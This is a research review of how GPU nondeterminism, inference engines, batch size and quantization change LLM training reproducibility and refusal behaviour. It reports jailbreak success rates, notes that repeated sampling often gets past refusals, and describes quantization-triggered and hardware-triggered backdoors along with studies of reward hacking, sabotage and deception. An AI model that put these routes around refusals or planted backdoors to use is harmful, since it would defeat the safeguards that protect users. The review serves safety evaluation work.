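Agreement between the sampler and the trainer can also save time. Some RL systems run an extra forward pass to recompute the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's kernels. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-TIK*, made the two sets of kernels match and skipped that pass, which raised throughput by an average of 10% across 12 training configurations. They caution that matching kernels do not remove the differences between versions of the policy, so asynchronous training may still need the extra pass.

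### Why another type of GPU gives different bits

A batch-invariant kernel fixes the order of addition on one type of GPU. On another type, the software may choose different block sizes, because the best choice depends on the chip. Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic tuning on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same settings on all three for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. Repeating the tuning on one GPU changed the settings for one of the nine shapes.

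Even identical settings would not be enough to repeat a run exactly, because NVIDIA does not document how its tensor cores add products internally, and the method changes between generations. Software may also round the inputs of a nominally FP32 multiplication to 10 mantissa bits and run it on tensor cores.

Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method reduces these differences. It stores weights in BF16, converts each matrix to FP32 when needed, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. Tokens then rarely change, but the logits still can. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast's multiplication on seven cases, and the three GPUs never all returned the same bits. The differences were at most about five millionths of the output's scale, so a token would change only if the top two candidates were almost exactly tied. LayerCast is also slow, because the GPU has to read an FP32 copy of every weight matrix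 for each forward pass.

ReproFuse, an alternative to LayerCast, reads the BF16 weights directly and widens them inside the multiplication kernel. It uses the GPU's ordinary multiply-and-add instruction instead of tensor cores, and an industry standard defines that instruction's result to the last bit. The matrix's dimensions alone determine the block sizes and the order of addition. The three GPUs produced identical bits in all seven cases, and complete runs were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast.

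ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Attention and normalisation still use the engine's own FP32 code, which could differ between chips. ReproFuse is also designed for inference, so repeating an RL run on another type of GPU would still require an equivalent method for the backward pass.

### Is an exact repeat the right aim?

Repeating a run exactly is very useful for finding faults. Qiu and Yao relied on replaying a failed run to trace the FlashAttention failure. *DeepSeek-V4* similarly argues that deterministic training lets engineers trace a sudden rise in the loss to its numerical cause or identify faulty hardware.

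An exact repeat is less helpful for judging whether a change to the training method works. Suppose a developer runs a deterministic system twice, with slightly different learning rates, and the second run scores three points higher. The new learning rate may be better, or the gain may only reflect the variation in scores that any tiny change would cause. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers by Summers and Dinneen, in which changing one bit of one initial weight produced about as much variation in final performance as any other source of randomness. The developer needs several runs at each learning rate to tell which explanation is right.

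Turning on deterministic kernels changes the course of training. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, training in deterministic mode was exactly repeatable, but it diverged from the default version within the first steps. Its repeatability does not show that its results are typical.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends training with several seeds and warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence." It cites Henderson et al. (2018), who found that high variance made deep RL results hard to interpret. Language-model research often doesn't follow this advice because each run is expensive. Every original main result in *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), which trains agents for simulated shopping and household tasks, comes from one run with seed 0, though an appendix adds a second seed for some of them.

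There appears to be no large study of how much RL results for language models vary across seeds, but smaller comparisons suggest that the variation matters. When Yu and colleagues tested mismatch corrections, many differences between methods were no larger than those between seeds. Runs with the same seed can also end differently. When Gao and Gao repeated one seed of their Fair Cast runs on zebra puzzles, the repeat collapsed but the original run did not.

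Rounding can have similarly large effects outside RL. *Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (2026) trained language models whose weights take only two values. Repeated runs with the same seed usually differed in loss by at most about 0.02 nats, but in one unstable setting rounding could determine whether training stalled.

### Does retraining reproduce safety behaviour?

Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, although their models had no RL training. They gave each pretrained model the same safety training, first supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They then sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. For every pair of models, they calculated how closely the non-refusal rates matched from prompt to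 prompt, correcting for sampling noise.

| What the two models had in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run; only the order of the safety-training data differed | 0.985 |
| Pretraining seed, code and type of GPU, but separate pretraining runs | 0.851 |
| Pretraining data, but different seeds | 0.814 |

If the second pair of pretraining runs had matched bit for bit, their correlation should have been close to 0.985. GPU nondeterminism alone therefore lowered the correlation by nearly four fifths as much as a new seed did. On harmless prompts, which a model should answer, the two reruns were no more alike than runs with different seeds. Only one model had such reruns, with just 1 billion weights, so the exact proportions may not hold for other models.

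Repeating a pretraining run on the same data can greatly change the results of red-teaming, the search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates across 25 sets of pretraining data. When two models were pretrained separately on the same data, the same template was the most effective against both in only 27% of pairs.

RL fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained model, so the first row of the table is the closer comparison. It suggests that repeating only the later stage preserves most of a model's weaknesses. But supervised training and DPO used the same fixed answers in every run, whereas an RL model learns from responses it generates itself. A small early difference could change its later training data, and the correlation may then be lower.

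Overall rates can also shift when only the fine-tuning seed changes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions with five seeds and measured how often the models fulfilled 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the rate was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Answers were sampled at temperature 0.7, so some of that gap is sampling noise. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for several ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse. Between seeds, the rate of unsafe answers differed by up to 2.3 percentage points, and the rate of refusing harmless requests by up to 8.0. These experiments changed the seed on purpose, so they don't show how much rounding alone would contribute.

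There is almost no evidence from RL itself. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeated, in a small simulated environment, an experiment on reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Most of its pilot runs used a single seed. The runs with a learned approval signal showed no hacking, but they lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agents may not have learned enough to hack the reward. The paper notes that results from its training software can vary between runs even with fixed seeds, but it does not measure the effect on hacking.

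No published study appears to have repeated a language model's RL training, with the same seed or in another numeric format, and compared the resulting models for refusals or reward hacking. The experiments on numerical mismatch measured rewards and accuracy, almost entirely on mathematics, code and puzzles. A direct test would start several RL runs from one model, some with the same seed and some with different seeds, and compare their refusals prompt by prompt, as Chang and colleagues did for pretraining.

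## Do refusals change with batch size, inference software and hardware?

With the weights fixed, a different serving configuration can turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse, but it seldom does. A model's first few words usually determine whether it refuses or helps. For a plainly harmful request, a safety-trained model should give a refusal a much higher logit than a helpful opening, and rounding differences between configurations are too small to reverse a large gap. Borderline prompts are the ones at risk, because the two openings score almost equally.

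### Batch size

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes four linked studies, and the later ones greatly weaken the impression left by the first. The first study ran the same prompts through three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using greedy decoding and batches of 1 to 32. Three sets of prompts tested safety with harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions that invite biased answers. Three other sets, which tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, served as a control. If batching only disturbed the text at random, it should flip the labels on safety and control prompts about equally often.

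Under automatic scoring, 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels flipped. In a smaller repeat on a selected subset of prompts, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. The engine may not process requests together even if they are sent at the same moment, so Kadadekar also submitted explicit batches. The two methods agreed in 99.4% of cases.

Scoring errors may explain much of why batching seemed to affect safety more than capability. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent safety flips, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a flip. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or one label in 600. There is no corrected rate for the capability labels, but they probably contain fewer scoring errors, because a program can check a multiple-choice answer more reliably than it can recognise a refusal.

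The second study extended the test to 15 models and found no such gap between safety and capability labels, with safety labels flipping 0.94 times as often. The safety flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. These rates come from automatic scoring without manual review, so the true rates may be lower. The type of safety training didn't predict how often a model's safety labels flipped, although 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

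How often batching changed a model's text at all was a better predictor of the safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.91. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, since an automatic scorer can't change its label unless the text changes. This measure is still useful to developers, who can compare texts without judging whether each one is safe.

In the third study, Kadadekar kept the batch size at eight and varied the other requests in the batch. This had no detectable effect on the overall results, which rules out a large effect of batch composition but not a small one. The study could reliably detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate from the first study. The server's records also confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

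The studies also disagree about the direction of the flips:

| Study | Towards compliance or another unsafe answer | Towards refusal or another safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, after correcting a text-processing error | 26 | 18 |
| Fifteen models | 81 | 159 |
| Batch composition | 28 | 3 |

A split as uneven as 26 to 18 would often occur by chance. If every flip is independent, the other two splits are too uneven to occur often by chance, but they go in opposite directions. The 31 flips in the last row come from three conditions with about ten flips each. If the same few prompts flipped in all three conditions, those flips are much weaker evidence than 31 separate cases. Batching may make particular models more or less safe, but these results give no reason to expect it to make models less safe in general.

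### A test of the cause

In the fourth study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose scores had changed with the batch in the first study. Each case ran on the same H100 server with vLLM's standard kernels and again with its batch-invariant kernels.

| Kernels | Cases | Changed text | Label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55 | 25 | 22 |
| Batch-invariant | 55 | 0 | 0 |

This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused these flips. The prompts, models, server and way of sending requests stayed the same, and changing the kernels removed every difference in the text, as it had in the Thinking Machines test.

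Kadadekar chose the 55 cases because they had flipped before, so the 40% flip rate doesn't measure how often refusals flip in general. The test also couldn't find prompts that were stable in the first study but would flip on the new server. A separate account, *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum*, limits its hypotheses to the selected cases and classifies the result as evidence about the mechanism.

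Thirty-three of the 55 cases did not flip again, and of the 22 that did, only 15 flipped in the original direction. A list of fragile prompts compiled on one set-up may therefore be poor at predicting which prompts are fragile on another. Batch-invariant kernels make answers consistent, but a borderline prompt may then get the same harmful answer every time.

All four studies have the same author, and only one person reviewed the 63 apparent flips. Most of the models were small, and all the answers came from greedy decoding. The rates could be quite different for the large models behind commercial services, which usually sample their answers.

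### Inference engines

Changing the engine can have a larger effect than changing the batch. Pape and colleagues ran JailbreakBench, a benchmark built on 100 harmful requests, on two of the models from their engine comparison. The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the model gave the harmful answer.

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
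| Ollama | 42.9 | 2.0 |
| SGLang | 47.1 | 2.0 |
| LMDeploy | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| llama.cpp | 48.2 | 2.0 |
| transformers | 48.9 | 2.0 |
| vLLM | 51.8 | 2.0 |

The DeepSeek reasoning model's rates differ by 8.9 points, while Llama's are identical. Llama's refusals were thus much more robust than its arithmetic, which Ollama's default settings had made worse. Llama refused 98% of the requests, so few of them were probably borderline for it, whereas the DeepSeek model complied with about half.

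Hidden defaults probably explain some of the spread in attack success rates. Ollama has the lowest rate, and its duplicate start token and repetition penalty had already worsened the DeepSeek model's performance in mathematics. On graduate-level science questions, the model's responses averaged more than 9,000 tokens fewer in Ollama than in the reference software. The model may therefore have been worse at producing a usable harmful answer, rather than more inclined to refuse. Pape and colleagues did not repeat the jailbreak test with the defaults corrected, which would have settled the question.

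Defaults are less likely to explain the differences among the other engines. LMDeploy also added the extra start token, yet its rate is within 0.2 points of SGLang's. SGLang and vLLM are 4.7 points apart, and the experimenters found no hidden change to the prompt in either.

Random flips could produce differences of this size. If a fifth of the labels differed between any two engines, with flips equally likely in both directions, the highest and lowest of six engines would typically be about 8 points apart on 100 requests. The true share is unknown because only the totals are available, but a fifth is plausible, since this model's final answers on the mathematics test differed between Ollama and the reference software for 27% of the questions.

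Pape and colleagues averaged each rate over 12 seeds, and the standard deviations were only 0.3 to 1.3 points, but this doesn't make the gaps between engines more certain. The seed has no effect under greedy decoding, and most engines got exactly the same mathematics score with all 12. The small variation on JailbreakBench probably came mostly from GPT-4o mini, the language model that judged the answers. Repeated runs show how stable one engine is on these 100 requests, but the engines' ranking might change with a different set of requests.

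Engines can also create apparent refusals in tests of agents. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent four engines the same request for a model to use a software tool. Ollama rejected the request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before the model ran, while llama.cpp ran the same weights. With default settings, vLLM rejected the request for both models tried, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text.

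The test software recorded Ollama's rejections as ordinary replies from the model, so a simple analysis would have given Gemma-3-4B a score of 0% for valid tool calls. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, Gemma's replies all contained a valid call. They measured only whether models could use tools, but if a safety test with the same fault counted not using a dangerous tool as safe behaviour, a model that never received the request would get a perfect score.

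### Compared with ordinary sampling noise

Refusals also vary because most services choose tokens at random. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

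The results at temperature zero separate the two sources of variation, because the seed has no effect there and the five runs are repeats. Larsen used vLLM with its default kernels and a batch size of 32, and the text still changed between runs. For each temperature, the table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label across the five runs, and the percentage of individual answers whose label differed from the most common one for that request.

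| Model | Requests with a flip, temperature 0 | Requests with a flip, temperature 1 | Answers off the majority, temperature 0 | Answers off the majority, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Individual labels differed from the majority label more often at temperature one than at temperature zero, about five times as often for Llama and about two to three times as often for the other models. Sampling therefore has the larger effect, but the variation under greedy decoding is not negligible.

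Some of that variation came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sampled its answers. Larsen found that the judge sometimes gave mixed labels even when all five greedy responses to a request were identical in every character. This happened for 9 of 154 such requests with Qwen2.5, but only 1 of 643 with Llama. If the judge was equally inconsistent on Qwen2.5's other requests, it alone would have produced about 51 of that model's 81 flips.

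Llama's figures therefore isolate numerical effects better. Its text varied between greedy runs on 233 of the 876 requests, and the label flipped on about 45 of those, or roughly one in five.

This is far more than the 0.16% in Kadadekar's first study, but Larsen counted a request as flipped if any of five runs differed, while Kadadekar's rate comes from comparing pairs of conditions. Larsen also used a third label, partial compliance, which creates more opportunities for a flip. When Larsen merged this label with full compliance, the average share of flipped requests across all 20 settings fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal reduced the share to 11.4%.

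A test with many ambiguous requests will also find more flips than one with only blatant ones. In Larsen's set, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. Nobody has run both protocols on the same models and prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

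Larsen also calculated how often a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B had the same label as the majority of a larger set of answers, this time with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. With sets of five answers, the labels matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at temperature one. Across all 20 settings, they matched 92.5% of the time. These percentages slightly overstate the agreement because the single answer was part of the larger set.

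Sampling is also the easier way around a refusal, because a user can repeat a question but can't control the server's batches. Among the pairs of model and request for which Larsen saw at least one fully compliant answer, the median expected number of attempts before the first such answer was two, though the model nearly always answered some of these requests.

### Hardware, long tasks and deception

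No published study appears to have compared an ordinary model's refusals on different types of chip with the same software and settings. Pape and colleagues repeated their mathematics test on a second type of GPU, but not their jailbreak test. In other experiments, changing the chip often changed the generated text but barely changed average accuracy. Refusal rates may likewise barely change, with a few borderline prompts flipping in each direction, but this is a guess.

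In *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that a model refuses in one numeric format and answers in another. Their method usually found one, while random search found almost none. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Sander and colleagues (2026) altered models to behave normally on most hardware and harmfully on a chosen platform. Neither result shows how often an unaltered model would change its answer to an ordinary prompt.

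Long agent tasks should be more sensitive than single refusals, because two runs have many more chances to diverge. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each configuration. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks in one of the two agent frameworks, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. At its recommended temperature of 0.6, the standard deviation was 1.4 points, so setting the temperature to zero did not make the score more repeatable.

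Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature zero to both the inference engine and the environment, where a tool may respond differently or take longer, but they didn't separate the two effects. Repeating the runs with batch-invariant kernels would show how much variation the environment alone causes.

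Their tasks measured skill, and there seems to be no equivalent for safety. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether models tend to sabotage safety research. They found some evidence against this, but acknowledged that an untested trigger might cause sabotage.

No published test of deception or sabotage appears to have varied the batch size, kernels or chip while keeping everything else fixed. Such a test would need to repeat each scenario many times on every set-up, because two runs of a long task can differ even when nothing has changed. It would also need to compare results scenario by scenario, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate.

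## Does quantization change safety behaviour?

People who run an open-weight model on a laptop or phone usually run a 4-bit copy, often made by a third party, while the developer tested the 16-bit original. Rounding the weights to 4 bits disturbs a model more than a change of batch does, and several studies have found that it changes how often models refuse. Whether refusals rise or fall, and by how much, depends on the model, the quantization method and the prompts.

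### How a program rounds weights to 8 or 4 bits

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides each weight matrix into groups of, for example, 64 neighbouring weights. In each group it finds the smallest and largest weight and spaces 2^b allowed values evenly between them, where b is the number of bits. The gap between allowed values, called the scale, is

s = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1).

The file stores a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1 for each weight, plus one scale and one offset for the group. To recover a weight, the engine multiplies its whole number by the scale and adds the offset.

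If the weights in a group run from −0.030 to 0.045, the sixteen 4-bit values are 0.005 apart, and a weight of 0.0121 becomes 0.010. With 8 bits, the values are 17 times closer together. A single extreme weight can make the rounding much coarser for the whole group. If the largest weight were 0.300, the 4-bit values would be 0.022 apart, and all the weights between −0.030 and 0.045 would round to only four of them. Smaller groups limit how many weights an extreme one affects, but they need more scales and offsets. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset per group, groups of 64 use 4.5 bits per weight and groups of 32 use 5.

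Other common 4-bit methods change how the program picks the stored values, or which values it can store:

- GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the ones it has not yet rounded to offset the error so far.
- AWQ also uses sample text. Before rounding, it rescales the input channels of each matrix so that the most important ones lose less precision, and it undoes the rescaling in neighbouring layers.
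- Q4_K_M, a popular format in llama.cpp, keeps most matrices in about 4 bits and some in about 6.
- MXFP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, so its allowed values are closer together near zero. Each block of 32 weights shares a power-of-two scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight.

An engine can also quantize the key-value cache, which holds the keys and values of earlier tokens. This happens while the model is running, so the errors depend on the text, whereas weight quantization happens once, before deployment, and adds the same error to the weights for every prompt. An operator can turn on cache quantization with an engine setting, without changing the model file.

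### Two models that changed in opposite directions

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each model's builds answered the same prompts with greedy decoding, so Kaya could compare their answers in pairs. Rerunning two of the 16-bit models on 100 prompts each reproduced every token, so run-to-run variation does not explain the differences between builds.

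The first test used 400 jailbreak prompts and let the model choose how to begin its reply. The second used 562 plainly harmful requests and measured how easily the model stops refusing once an answer has begun. For this test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, written by a copy of the model whose refusals had been removed. In both tests, another language model judged whether the reply did what the user had asked.

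On the jailbreak prompts, the 16-bit Llama model complied with 180 (45.0%) and the default 4-bit build with 139 (34.8%). Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit build complied on 13. The remaining 333 pairs had matching labels and cancel out, so the net shift is

(13 − 54) / 400 = −41 / 400 = −10.25 percentage points,

or −10.3 as Kaya reports it. If each of the 67 changed labels had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about once in two million attempts. The 8-bit build complied 1.3 points less often than the original, which is within the range of chance.

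The 4-bit Llama model also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% before quantization, so it had not become better at recognising harm. This comparison was exploratory and rests on 22 changed labels. The model refused ordinary safe requests about as often as before.

Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour changed only with the forced start. Its 4-bit build continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The label changed towards harm on 68 prompts and away from it on 33, a net shift of 6.2 points. With human labels, the estimated shift was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. The direction of the shift is better established than its size, because Kaya was the only human labeller and much of the gap between the two estimates comes from replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as the model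 began to comply.

Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either test. On an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, its 4-bit build complied 10 points more often than the original, but the difference shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Kaya might have reported a third shift without the second set of prompts.

### Is the size of the rounding error responsible, or its pattern?

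Any large enough disturbance to the weights might make a given model refuse more often or less often. Kaya tested this by recording the error E that 4-bit rounding adds to each weight matrix W and building 16-bit models with altered versions of that error. A mirrored version used W − E, which reverses the sign of every error. Shuffled versions rearranged the errors within each group of 64 weights, and Gaussian versions replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Others halved or doubled the real error.

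The table gives the change in compliance relative to the 16-bit original, in percentage points.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, in a 16-bit model | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three versions) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
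| Gaussian (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shuffled and Gaussian errors moved each model in both directions, with average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. If only size mattered, they would have moved each model in the same direction as the real error. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error up or down changed the shift nearly in proportion. Kaya concludes that the direction depends on the particular rounding error. The error's size mainly affects how large the shift is.

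The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Neither mirrored build differed significantly from its original, though both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. The six random errors changed Llama's compliance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the real build's 10.3-point drop is large for a random error but still possible. The three shuffled errors, which kept the same set of values in every group, lowered Llama's compliance by an average of 4.8 points, nearly half the real effect. Part of Llama's shift may therefore be a general response to errors of this kind.

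Kaya also tried other quantization methods on the same two models and prompts:

| Method | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

Builds with the same number of bits had different effects. Round-to-nearest with groups of 32 and Q4_K_M both take 5 bits per weight, but round-to-nearest raised Qwen's harmful replies by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model. The MXFP4 result for Llama is puzzling because its errors were almost unrelated to those of the default method (cosine similarity of 0.07, where 1 means the same direction), yet both methods made the model comply less. This could be chance, or the two kinds of error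 may share a feature that Kaya's controls did not isolate.

A developer can't predict these shifts from how well the quantized model predicts text. At 4 bits, Llama's text prediction worsened less than that of the other two models, but its refusals on the jailbreak prompts changed the most. With half the real quantization error, its predictions were almost unchanged, but it already complied 5.8 points less often. Internal measurements didn't identify the affected builds either. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's internal values. The real error shifted both models along this direction in the expected way, but so did other errors that didn't change behaviour.

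### Refusal, quality and deception in other studies

Kadadekar asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a quantized model still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compares 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to 7 billion weights. Kadadekar labelled a combination a hidden danger if refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points but text quality did not fall more than two points below the baseline. Nine combinations met this definition, including seven of the 11 that used AWQ or GPTQ.

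Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell the most, by 68 percentage points with GPTQ and 62 with AWQ, while its text became more similar to the reference answers. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by 12 points with GPTQ and 16 with AWQ. These figures depend on how Kadadekar scored refusals. Using a judge model's labels, the largest change was 57 points, and for one combination the refusal rate based on those labels differed by 65 points from the rate based on counting refusal phrases. Rescoring with a second judge model did not remove any combination from the list of hidden dangers.

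For Llama-3.2-3B, Kadadekar found that GPTQ and AWQ lowered the refusal rate by 21 to 23 points, whereas Kaya found that GPTQ reduced compliance and AWQ changed it very little. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests, Kaya used jailbreaks, and they tested different builds. Two files labelled "AWQ" can contain different rounding errors, because these also depend on the sample text and software used to make each file. The studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, which changed the judged refusal rate by no more than 2.7 points in any of Kadadekar's six models.

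Other researchers have found little change at 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov et al., 2026) tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights on 313 forbidden requests. Converting the weights to 8 bits, or to the 4-bit format NF4, changed each model's rate of harmful answers by less than three percentage points. One model, which had been modified to remove its refusals, answered about 90% of the requests harmfully in every format.

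Quantization can also change refusal and deception by different amounts. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), Agnihotri, Xu and Vath tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts each from SORRY-Bench, which contains unsafe requests, and DeceptionBench, which they used to measure how often the model goes along with requests to deceive. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model complied.

| Weights | SORRY-Bench | DeceptionBench |
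|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14.7 | 42.7 |
| INT8 | 13.3 | 47.0 |
| AWQ | 11.0 | 45.3 |
| INT4 | 19.0 | 53.7 |

INT8 and AWQ moved the two rates in opposite directions, but by no more than 13 prompts out of 300, which could easily be due to chance. The 11-point rise in deception under INT4 is less likely to be chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the deception prompts are more ambiguous and therefore more sensitive to quantization. The model followed ordinary instructions almost as well in INT4 as in BF16, so it had not broken down in general.

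The smaller Qwen3-1.7B largely broke down in INT4. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of repetitive, incoherent answers rose from 3% to 42%, and its score on a programming test fell from 41% to 9%. Some of the apparent loss of safety may come from the judge labelling incoherent text as compliance.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 450 harmful medical requests. With 4-bit GPTQ, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, although its scores on two medical exams fell by less than one point. The paper reports this 6.6-point drop as 17.8%, the relative change. The refusal rate of Meditron-7B, a medical model, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, while Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often. At 8 bits, no model's refusal rate fell substantially.

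These studies concern ordinary quantization, but an attacker can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and harmfully once someone quantizes it.

### Quantizing the key-value cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights of eleven models in 16 bits and rounded only the cached keys and values, mostly by simulating the rounding in software. The models had 3.8 to 72 billion weights. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the effect of a 4-bit cache varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 10.0%, while those of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B changed by less than two percentage points. With a 2-bit cache, every model lost at least 40% of its refusals.

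Xu and colleagues trace much of the difference to a few channels, or positions in the key and value vectors, whose values vary far more than the rest. If all the channels share a scale, the most variable ones determine its range. At 4 bits, the scale has 15 steps, so a channel with a tenth of the widest range covers only one and a half steps and loses most of its information. In some models, the information needed for refusal appears to lie in these narrower channels. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced the share of refusals that Gemma-2-9B lost at 2 bits from 92% to 3%. This hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, but keeping the cache of its first two layers in 16 bits reduced the share of refusals it lost at 4 bits from 90% to 2%.

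The Qwen result suggests that the 4-bit cache broke the model generally, rather than making it newly willing to help with harmful requests. The model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 6.5 to about 45,000, so any routine check would have caught the fault. It also refused 97% of a set of safe prompts, up from 5%.

A test with real 8-bit caches in vLLM is more relevant to current services. Qwen2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests with a 16-bit cache, 93 with an E4M3 cache and 69 with the coarser E5M2. In the simulation, an 8-bit cache with evenly spaced values didn't change the refusal rate. Kaya's finding of no detectable shift with 8-bit weights therefore doesn't apply to every use of 8 bits.

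### Individual flips or net shift?

Xu and colleagues treat the share of original refusals that turn into compliance as the safety-critical measure. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, because 50 of the 520 requests changed from refusal to compliance and 44 changed the other way.

Kaya relies on the net shift instead, because even an 8-bit build changes many labels. In the forced-start test, the 8-bit builds flipped 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of labels compared with the 16-bit originals, but the net shifts were +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, none distinguishable from zero. Many replies in this test are borderline because a compliant opening is already supplied.

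The next table compares the two measures, with the share of original refusals lost in the last column. The counts are calculated from the published rates. For Kaya's tests, "refusal" includes any reply that did not do what the user asked.

| Comparison with the 16-bit version | Towards compliance | Towards refusal | Flip rate | Net shift in compliance | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit weights, forced start | 29 | 25 | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 6.3% |
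| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights, jailbreaks | 13 | 54 | 16.8% | −10.3 points | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit cache, AdvBench | 50 | 44 | 18.1% | +1.2 points | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, E5M2 cache, AdvBench | 30 | 0 | 30.0% | +30.0 points | 30.3% |

The last column ignores flips towards refusal, so it gives almost the same figure for a build with no detectable shift and for one that had become much less compliant. The two approaches agree for the E5M2 cache because the original model refused 99 of the 100 requests, so at most one could flip towards refusal.

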